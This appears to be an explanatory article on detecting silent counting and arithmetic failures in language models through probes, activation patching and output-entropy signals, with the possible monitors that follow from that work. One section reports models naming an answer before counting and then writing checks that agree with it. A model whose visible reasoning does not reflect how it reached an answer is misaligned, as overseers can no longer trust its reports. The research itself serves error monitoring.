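# Internal signs of failed computation in language models

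## Silent failures and what would count as an internal sign

Language models sometimes get a simple procedure wrong and report the result exactly as they would a correct one. For example, Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave several models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and told them to reply with only the number of apples. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small openly available model from Meta, replied "8", and a larger model in the same series replied "14".

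Neither reply includes a warning. The "8" has the same form as the smaller model's correct "10" for a list of ten different words. Repeating the question does not reveal the error either. Venkatesh used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so all ten repetitions had to produce the same answer. A silent failure is a wrong result that has the same form and apparent confidence as a right one.

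A model's reply is the last step of a long calculation, and researchers with access to the model can record the numbers it computes along the way, called activations. If these look different when the model has lost count, miscopied a string or dropped a carry, a monitor could read them as the model works and flag errors that aren't visible in the text. Whether they do look different is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on what counts as a sign.

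### Parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in terms of a residual stream. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum, one for each token position, is the residual stream.

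A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head gives each earlier position a weight and writes a weighted mix of what it reads there into the current position. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. With x for the vector that enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling:

x′ = x + (outputs of the attention heads)

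x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The output layer turns the last layer's vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities.

Information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it, and the output layer depends mostly on a small share of the stream's dimensions. So a correct count could remain in the stream from an early layer to the last without much effect on the number the model prints.

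### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. To build a count probe, researchers run the model on lists of known length, save the residual stream x at the last token, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b comes close to the true count. Training the probe does not change the model. This probe is called linear because it uses only a weighted sum. Other probes have layers of their own and can pick up more complicated patterns, which is sometimes a disadvantage.

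The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which token scores highest at that depth. It needs no training, but its results in early layers are often nonsense, and it misses any information that the stream holds in a form unrelated to output tokens.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses to answer. Copying activations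 from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are enough to restore the right answer, while copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the model needs the originals. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces an activation with zeros or an average.

AUROC measures how well a score separates failures from successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect.

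### Three kinds of internal sign

A failure could show up inside the model in at least three ways. The names for them here are working labels, not established terms.

A disagreement signal arises when the value read from the activations differs from the value the model outputs. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, built one for three-digit addition in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. One probe reads the first digit the model is about to print, another reads the first digit of the correct sum, and a mismatch counts as an error. This kind of signal works only if the activations contain the correct value. If a model loses count internally and prints that wrong count, the two values match and the error goes undetected.

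An anomaly signal is a difference between a run's internal pattern and the pattern of successful runs, so nobody has to know the right value to detect it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), for instance, uses the way the residual stream changes from layer to layer to separate correct from incorrect reasoning. However, an unusual question can produce an unusual pattern even when the answer is good.

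An explicit error signal is a state in which the model itself represents that something has gone wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge each answer. A linear probe on the line break right after the answer, before the model was asked to judge it, predicted the model's verdict. Among wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of behavioural signals. Patching these activations also restored error detection after the researchers had corrupted the answer, which is evidence that the model uses them. The probe predicts which errors the model will reject when asked, but the model rejected only a minority and endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. The questions also tested recall of facts, so there was no procedure for the model to lose track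 of.

### Four separate questions

The claim that a model "knows" it has failed can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another:

1. Is the right value readable from the activations?
2. Does the model use that value to produce its answer?
3. Do the activations tell failed runs from successful ones?
4. Does the sign come early enough to act on?

A probe can read a value from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that value. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which researchers removed grammatical properties from a model's representations. Removing a property that probes could read accurately did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much. In another experiment covered by the review, adjusting activations along a probe's direction improved the model's grammar on test sentences, which suggests that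 the model did use that information. Researchers can only tell whether a model uses a particular property by intervening on it.

A value can be readable inside a model without distinguishing failures from successes. If a probe recovers the correct count equally well whether the model prints the right number or a wrong one, we can detect the error only by comparing the probe's reading with the printed number. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports a stronger version of this problem in chains of arithmetic. A probe detected a planted mistake in an earlier step with an AUROC above 0.98, but its AUROC stayed near 0.5, or chance, when it was used to predict whether the mistake would make the final answer wrong.

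A probe that reads a model's activations too late may only detect an answer the model has already written. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs its layers four times on every token, and at first read its activations up to the line where it gives its final answer. An audit then showed that, in one set of logic questions, 56% of the usable answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line. When Kirin read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

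An internal signal can also appear before any failure has occurred. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests from the activations at the last token of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.881. The model has written no code at that point, so the probe is forecasting failure, perhaps usefully, rather than detecting a mistake in the writing. For a one-token reply such as a count, this distinction mostly disappears, because the model does the whole calculation while it processes the prompt. There is some reason to doubt that such forecasts work for procedures at all. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe on the question alone generalized from one set of factual questions to another, but not to mathematical reasoning.

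### What a successful probe leaves open

Even if a probe decodes the count or predicts failure with high accuracy, the activations may not reflect the state of the computation. Several more mundane explanations could also account for the probe's accuracy.

The probe may do the calculation itself. The activations contain the input, and a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so *Excess Separability* (2026) treats accuracy without a stated control as uninformative. For example, Sun and colleagues' probe for the correct digit might have found the two numbers and added them. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum became accurate only in deeper layers. If the sum probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded early. The test is sensible but not decisive, because deeper layers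 might hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

A probe can also memorise its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang correct for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity, which is the main reason for preferring linear probes. *RepProbe* (2026), a study of video models that count repeated actions, adds another reason. The output layer is itself a linear map on the final vector, so a linear probe there has no more capacity than the model's own readout.

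A simple probe can still measure the wrong thing. *RepProbe* had to check whether its probe measured the number of actions or just the duration of the clip. Lists of apples pose the same problem, because the count always equals the length of the list. Venkatesh trained the count probes on thirteen prompts with 3 to 15 items, and on those prompts alone, a probe that measured length would look the same as one that measured count. In Di Cicco's experiment, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that length predicts linearly, the probe's score fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. Most of the signal is therefore not length, but it could still be some other sign that the task is hard.

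Question difficulty is the hardest of these alternative explanations to rule out. On 1,164 further logic questions, Kirin found that token probabilities plus simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. Much of this signal was also present in the text, since a language model that Kirin trained to read the same tokens did about as well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper suggests this is because correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need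 not represent. This explanation is weaker for counting or addition, where the prompt determines the right answer.

Each rival explanation needs its own control. Researchers should test a probe on held-out problems and keep every run of a problem on the same side of the split; Kirin reports that related items on both sides of the split had inflated earlier results. Goel and colleagues went further and held out whole types of error. Failed and successful runs should match in length, or the analysis should remove the effect of length. A baseline that uses no activations shows how much can be predicted from the input alone. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) includes such a baseline for count probes in a small model, a readout from the true state of the task and the current token. This baseline was less accurate than the readout from activations.

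Interventions then test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, but a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that disrupting a component can make it look unimportant because backup components take over. Patching one site at a time can also miss effects that depend on several sites together. For idealised components with purely linear connections, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the class of interactions the paper considers when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

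A failed probe also proves little, because it shows only that this kind of probe could not read the quantity at this layer and position.

### Signals from the output

An internal sign also has to compete with cheaper signals. The simplest is token probability, the probability that the model gave to the token it printed. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

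H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If a model puts 99% on "8" and 1% on "10", the entropy H is about 0.06 (with natural logarithms), while an even split between the two gives 0.69. Neither value depends on how many apples there were. For longer answers, Goel and colleagues take the average or maximum entropy over all the tokens. Stated confidence is a different signal, obtained by asking the model how sure it is. The model replies in words or with a number, but that reply is also an output and can be fluent and wrong, just as the answer can.

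Kumaran and colleagues argue that token probability should be a poor error detector because, under greedy decoding, the printed token is by definition the most probable one, so this signal can never favour a different answer. The probability can still be high or low, and in their trivia experiment it predicted whether an answer was correct slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74). But among the wrong answers, it did not predict which ones the model would later reject (0.481), while stated confidence did to some extent (0.737).

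Beating random guessing is not enough to show that a probe makes reading activations worthwhile. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared how well a probe and a fitted entropy score predicted a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The entropy score reached an AUROC of 0.727 and the probe scored 0.033 higher, but with 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141.

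## Working counters: line lengths, target lengths and step-by-step lists

To recognise when a model has lost count, we need to know what its count normally looks like. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for ending lines of text at a fixed width, a task that hardly looks like counting.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often limit lines to a fixed number of characters. To continue such a text, a model must predict a line break wherever the next word would not fit. The text usually doesn't state the limit, and tokens aren't labeled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

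In one of their examples, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum.", would take ten more, including the space before it. The model has to break the line, which requires the current character count, the line limit and the length of the next word.

The count comes from attention heads in the first two layers. For the first few tokens of a line, each head puts its attention on the previous line break, then spreads it over recent tokens. The attention left on the break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this number into characters, at about four per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across both layers account for 97%.

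Although a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, something like a helix, and not on a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95% of the curve's variance. On a straight line, 150 positions would either need enormous vectors or sit too close together to tell apart, and giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise in which only neighbouring counts have similar activations.

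The model uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for a different count, the model's predictions of where to break the line changed. Deleting that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

Next, the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores at the earlier line breaks on a curve of its own. An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier position s by multiplying a query vector from the current position t with a key vector from s:

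weight ∝ exp(q_t · k_s), where q_t = W_Q x_t and k_s = W_K x_s

Here x is the residual stream, W_Q and W_K are matrices belonging to the head, and the formula leaves out some scaling. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that a count of c lines up with a width slightly larger than c. A circle is enough to show why this works. Put count c at angle ωc and width k at angle ωk, and let the head turn the count by a further ωε. The product is then

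q · k = cos(ω(k − c − ε))

which peaks when k − c = ε, that is, when ε characters remain. This holds for a line of 60 characters and for one of 140. With counts on a straight line, the product of c and k would simply keep growing, with no peak near the end of the line.

A single boundary head is imprecise, and one such head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model sums the outputs of about three heads with different offsets, which separates all the distances that matter.

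In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where the line should break. Gurnee and colleagues computed this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it predicted the correct line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

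Even when the counter works, the count is approximate. Probes that predict the exact count after the second layer have a typical error of five characters, which is enough to put a short word on the wrong line.

### Inserted text that disrupts the count

In git diffs, which list changes to code files, some of the heads that attend from one line break to the previous one attend to the string "@@" instead. There, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The insertion caused the heads to attend to the "@@" as well as the line break, and it disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

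They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same two places. The original probability of a line break was 0.79, and most strings lowered it only moderately. A few, mostly strings that occur in code, such as "||" and "}}", lowered it much more. Strings that drew more attention away in the counting heads tended to change the prediction more. When the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter, its choices were consistent with a count that started at the "@@".

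This is close to an anomaly signal, because the attention pattern changes along with the error. But the same pattern is normal in a git diff, so a monitor would also have to identify the type of text.

The shape of the curve is a less promising sign. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that missed the correct width by 13.5 characters on average, with larger errors on wide lines. They trained one copy of the model only to make the helix more regular, and its error fell to 7.3 characters even though the training never scored the output. Another copy, trained on the line breaks themselves, reached a lower error of 4.6 characters, but its helix was hardly more regular than the original. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the original model's activations, 73% in the copy trained on line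 breaks and 93% in the copy trained on the helix. Pasting the more regular helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9 characters. These results compare versions of a model, not good and bad runs of the same one, but they give little reason to treat an irregular helix as a sign of failure.

### Counting down to a target length

Breaking a line at the right place is one case of stopping at a target length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) looked for a general mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They began with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets of up to ten words, nearly all the sentences were exactly the right length. For a target of 24 words, the median error was still under four words.

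To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers paired prompts that differed only in the requested length. They cut off the longer sentence just before the point where the shorter one would end, and copied in activations from the shorter prompt at the token "-word", which follows the number. From about layer 4 to layer 18, this sharply raised the score of the final word, making the model more likely to end the sentence early. Copying after layer 18 had almost no effect, which means that later positions already contained the target length.

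Three attention heads in layer 18 read from that token. One has its largest output early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third right before the end. Their combined output rises smoothly as the end approaches. Dunefsky and colleagues identified the heads by the size of these outputs, which is weaker evidence than the patching. The patching shows where the model uses the target length, but it does not show that these three heads account for all of that use.

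The target length can also be implicit. After two random character strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be just as long. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activations at the closing quotation marks with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. It evidently stores each string's length at the closing quotation mark, much as Haiku stores line widths at line breaks. As in Haiku, target lengths lie on one curve and positions on another, and the two are aligned so that each position best matches the target length equal to it.

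Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the end of quoted tweets, SHA-256 hashes (64-character strings that identify a file), table cells and haikus. These hand-picked examples show that the mechanism is versatile, but not how often models use it.

### Counting with and without written numbers

The model can do all of this without writing a number. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, on counting the repeated letters or words in a string and on producing a given number of them, from 10 to 100. Some prompts told the model to count explicitly with numbers or markers, some allowed counting only "in your mind", some forbade counting, and some gave no guidance. With explicit counting, the best models almost always produced the right number of items but still made many mistakes when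 counting a given sequence. None of the models counted systematically without being told to.

Hou and colleagues also recorded the last-layer activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it produced sequences. When it counted "mentally", the direction in which its activations varied most followed the number of items produced so far, with a rank correlation above 0.83. When it wrote the numbers down, this steady accumulation disappeared, and the same kind of analysis found dips at every multiple of ten. They conclude that when the model counts explicitly, it gets each number from the one before it and keeps no separate count.

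That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The last layer's vector largely determines the next token, so we would expect a numeral to dominate that vector when the next token is a numeral, and earlier layers could still hold a count. Hou and colleagues also suggest that the Llama models have no mechanism for comparing a running count with a target. Dunefsky and colleagues have since found such a mechanism in a model of the same family and size, though for sentences of about two dozen words, not for a hundred repetitions of "table".

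Behavioural evidence supports the idea that a written count depends on the previous number. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and start every reply with the number of records so far. In 20 undisturbed runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When each message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. Putting a block of irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong in every run, but the model's handling of the individual records got little or no worse.

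Serval did not examine activations. If the written number is the model's only count, an error in it would produce no disagreement signal.

### Lists counted in parts

A model that must count the items in a list and reply with only the total has no written running count to rely on. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal count it uses instead. The paper's tool, CountScope, copies the activations of one list item into an otherwise blank counting prompt and records which number the model gives. Given the activations of the sixth of nine identical items, Qwen2.5 7B answered "6" with a probability of 0.96.

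The model appears to update its count from the latest value. When the researchers copied the last two items of one list over the first two of another, the count at later items continued from the first list's total. This effect was strong when the question came before the list and weak when it came after. The commas also hold the count, often more clearly than the items do. When the researchers replaced every comma's activations with those of the first comma, accuracy collapsed even though the items were intact.

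This internal count is reliable only for short lists. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by dividing the list with vertical bars and having the model write a count for each part before giving the total. The table shows the share of exactly correct totals.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, 11–20 items | Qwen2.5 7B, 41–50 items | GPT-4o, 91–100 items | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items |
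|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, total only | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Plain list, step by step | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Divided list, total only | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Divided list, written partial counts | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

For Qwen and GPT-4o, neither the bars nor the written steps helped much alone. For Gemini, most of the improvement came from the bars, possibly because it is a reasoning model and already works through problems before it answers.

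Inside Qwen2.5 7B, the count restarts at every bar, so it stays within the range the model can handle. The last comma of each part holds that part's count. In layer 22, one attention head is especially important for carrying this count to where the model writes it, and another for adding up the total. Zeroing the activations of a part's last item and comma sharply reduced the probability of the correct count for that part.

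In a further test, the researchers took two replies that were already written and swapped the activations around the second partial count, leaving the text unchanged. If one reply gives partial counts of 7, 4 and 8 and the other gives 5, 6 and 3, the totals should be 19 and 14. The swap shifted them towards 21 and 12, as if the 4 and the 6 had changed places. The model adds up the values in its activations, which normally match the numbers in the text but can differ from them.

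### Lists counted one item at a time

Reasoning models often go through a list item by item without anyone dividing it for them. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short city-and-score records in long passages and asked models to count them. Without a chain of thought, median accuracy in 1,000-token passages fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. When models wrote a chain of thought before answering, average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

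A model that answers directly spreads its attention over all the records when it answers, while a model that writes a chain of thought has heads that concentrate on the next record just before listing it. Disabling these heads raised the error rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads in the same layers.

Shan and colleagues also found a running count in lists without written numbers, which complicates Hou and colleagues' account of explicit counting. They copied the activations of a later list item into the item before it, for example from the sixth into the fifth. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen then skipped a record, continuing with the seventh in this example, and in all 24 it followed that with the correct next record. The copied activations also contained the item's content, so the model might have used the city's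 name instead of a number to find its place.

When the model gives its total, it relies on the list it has written rather than the original records. Erasing the activations of the original records left Qwen's accuracy at 97%, while erasing those of the written list reduced it to 1%. Any item the model leaves out of its list will therefore also be missing from the total.

Shan and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify, from Qwen's activations, which item the model had reached. The classifier was right 98% of the time in the chain of thought, compared with 46% at the records in the prompt when the model answered directly. The written numbers may account for part of the difference, because the 98% comes from lists that were correct, complete and numbered. For the same reason, it does not measure how well the classifier works on lists that have gone wrong.

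### What a monitor could compare

For line breaks, a monitor could read the space remaining and the length of the next word, and check that the model breaks the line when the word is too long. This would catch a bad final decision but would probably miss the "@@" error, where the measurements themselves are wrong. It would be better to watch the attention of the counting heads. Gurnee and colleagues also interpret the strength of the count signal as the model's confidence in its count. That confidence might drop before an error, but they don't test this. A few lines of code can measure a line exactly, so such a monitor would mainly be useful for testing whether this kind of monitoring works at all.

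*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) provides two estimates of remaining length that could help check whether a model is keeping to a target length. One probe estimates at every token how much of the reply is left. Another predicts the total length from the prompt, and subtracting the length so far gives the second estimate. If the two differ, the model's tracking of length may have failed, or the reply may just have turned out longer than expected.

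The most direct comparison is possible when a model counts a list in parts, because a monitor can compare the count stored at a part's last comma with the number the model writes for that part. It can also check that the partial counts add up to the total without reading any activations. For lists written one item at a time, a monitor could check that the retrieval heads move to a new record at each step. If they skip a record or return to an old one, the total is likely to be wrong.

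Apparently nobody has yet measured how well any of these comparisons detects failures. The closest tests involve simpler counts. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), probes on seven models recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong, as a disagreement signal requires. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trains error detectors directly on the activations of models that count objects in images. On one small model, InternVL2-1B, the detectors scored above 90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. They did less well on Qwen3-VL models, which made fewer mistakes for the detectors to learn from.

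## Counting identical items beyond a model's limit

A disagreement signal is possible only if the activations contain the correct count, and for a long enough list they may not. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) studied what remains when a model can no longer count. They gave 205 models a sequence of one repeated letter and lengthened it until the answers went wrong, then examined the activations of six models below and above the limit.

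A sequence such as "a, a, a" isolates counting unusually well. Each item adds one to the total but is identical to the one before it, so nothing in the text indicates the current count.

### Finding the limit

Dai and Fan ask the model how many times "a" occurs in the sequence and instruct it to return only one integer. They test each length once, starting from a single item, and score a reply as correct only if the count is exact.

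In the study, counting capacity is the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure because it is usually an isolated slip. The study contains 296 scans, as many models were tested both with and without reasoning. In 284 scans, the model gave an exact answer at some length beyond its first error.

Instead, Dai and Fan fit two success rates to the whole scan, one below a cut and one above it. If a model answers exactly at c₁ of the k lengths below the cut and at c₂ of the n − k lengths above it, the rates are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the fit has the log-likelihood

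ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The counting capacity is the k with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Without that condition, the fit might select a drop from 100% to 95%, where the model can still count but is slightly less reliable. The log-likelihood with two rates must also exceed the log-likelihood with one rate by more than ln n. For example, suppose a model counts exactly at 48 of the first 50 lengths and at 3 of the next 20. The log-likelihood is about −16.9 with two rates and −40.9 with one. The improvement of 24 is far above ln 70 (about 4.2), so the model has a counting capacity of 50.

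That is the median in the study, where capacities range from 2 for Llama-3.2-1B, which counted eight apples in a list of ten, to 627 for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four of them) to 56 for models from 2026, while the typical context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew about eightyfold. Newer models don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, but its successor, Opus 4.7, reached fewer than 160.

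Counting breaks down quickly at the limit. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times around their limits, and in the pooled results, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over 26 lengths, or about a tenth of the model's capacity. The two-rate fit cannot show how quickly accuracy falls, because it assumes a sudden change. The limit's exact position is less certain, since one scan can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%.

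The limit also depends on the symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count 370 letters separated by commas but only 42 separated by section signs (§). Still, the limit depends mostly on the model, which explained about three quarters of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) across 16 models and 11 kinds of sequence.

Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89, but it followed a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word", so long procedures are not the problem in general. Each link is a different piece of text, so a model that reasons in writing can name the link it has reached. It can't identify the 90th "a" in this way because all the "a"s are identical.

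### Wrong answers past the limit

When the number of items exceeds a model's limit, the model often answers with one of a few round numbers. In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan found that multiples of 10 and 100 were especially common and that 500 was the most frequent wrong answer. A model can give the same round number for a wide range of true counts.

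Other errors follow a pattern. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its limit, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. Its last digit was usually right, and when Dai and Fan asked for only that digit, the model got it right in 233 of 240 tests, on sequences of up to 479 items. The model still made errors of 100 when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so these errors do not arise in writing out the final answer. They could still arise in its reasoning, which ran to a median of 1,800 tokens. Gemma 4 26B answered immediately, and its most common wrong answer was 10 too low.

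Many, but not all, of these failures are silent. Of the 45,287 replies in the study, 8.6% were something other than a single number, and these were concentrated past the limit. Most were blank, usually because a reasoning model had used up its token allowance before answering.

Reasoning helped with the divided and itemised lists in the previous section but does little here. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero. Half of the changes lay between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. With reasoning on, 16 models ran out of tokens before reaching a clear limit. Quadrupling their token allowance raised the overall median change to only one item, although ten of the 16 still had no clear limit.

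The written reasoning suggests why. In 434 of 697 failed attempts, the final number did not follow from the visible work. Some models named a number before counting anything, then wrote checks that agreed with it. Others rewrote the sequence and counted their own copy, which ended at a round number in 125 cases and ran past the true end in 96. One model whose capacity was 132 stopped counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. A language model helped classify these texts, and some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so these figures reflect what models display, not necessarily how they reach an answer.

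### Readouts at four depths

Dai and Fan studied the internals of six models with public weights, which they had answer immediately, without written reasoning. In each model they recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers and at the final layer. At each depth they trained a linear probe to predict the true count, using only sequences within the model's capacity, and tested it on counts that were not in its training data.

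Within that range, the readouts explained 94% to 99.9% of the variation in the count. Their typical error ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items. It was smallest in the early layers and grew two- to sixfold from the first recorded layer to the last. In three of the six models, the best readout, rounded to a whole number, matched the true count about as often as the model's own answer did. In the other three, it matched clearly more often.

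Past the limit, the early and late readouts move in opposite directions. Within the working range, both rise by one per added item because Dai and Fan fitted them to do so. As the count goes up to a fifth past the limit, for instance from 50 to 60 items, the readout at the first recorded layer still rises in all six models, but more slowly. The slope is 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five of them and only 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. At the last layer, the readout falls by 0.33 to 1.69 per added item. The models differ at the two depths in between. Three of them still show a rise at both, of less than 0.4 per item, while the rest show a fall at one depth or at both.

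The early readout therefore reflects magnitude but does not give the correct count. Past the limit, no readout at any recorded layer matched the true count more than 11% of the time, which was less often than the models' own answers did, so a monitor could not recover the right number from these readouts.

In the earlier version of the study, Dai and Fan found that the linear readout in Gemma 3 27B broke down at the same point as the answers, and they argued that the internal collapse predicted the failure. The six newer models do not support this as a general rule, because a monitor using only their first recorded layer would give a reading that mostly keeps rising.

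Part of the slower rise may come from the probes themselves. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* describes a similar probe for Qwen2.5 32B, trained on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested on lists of 11 to 15. At every layer, its average reading for the longer lists stayed near 9.9, close to the top of its training range, even for lists of 12 and 14 words, which the model usually counted correctly. Dai and Fan likewise trained their readouts on counts up to the model's limit and then applied them to higher counts. One could check for this effect by training a probe on the lower half of the range the model counts correctly and testing it on the upper half. If the slope drops there too, the drop beyond the limit is weak evidence of failure.

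The fall at the last layer is harder to explain this way, because a probe that has run out of range should level off rather than reverse. But any reading from the last layer may partly reflect the number the model is about to print.

### Separating count from length

As with the lists of apples, a probe trained on identical items could be measuring length instead of count. To separate the two, Dai and Fan mixed the target item with distractors and varied the number of targets independently of the total length. Separate probes could read each quantity, and their directions were nearly perpendicular in most cases. The models therefore represent count separately from length, at least within their working range.

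But the probe trained on identical items did not work on the mixed sequences. Dai and Fan interpret its early readout past the limit as a weakened count, but the probe never had to distinguish count from length, so the readout could instead reflect the sequence's approximate length. Testing mixed sequences that run past the limit would help settle this, since those in the study stayed within it.

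Even so, the models counted correctly in only 10% to 48% of the mixed sequences, although every target count was far below the number of identical items they could count. New probes trained on the mixed sequences came within one item of the true count in 43% to 86% of cases, more often than the model's own answer did in four of the six models. The probes had little advantage on exact counts, which they got right 19% to 29% of the time, more often than the model in three cases and less often in the other three.

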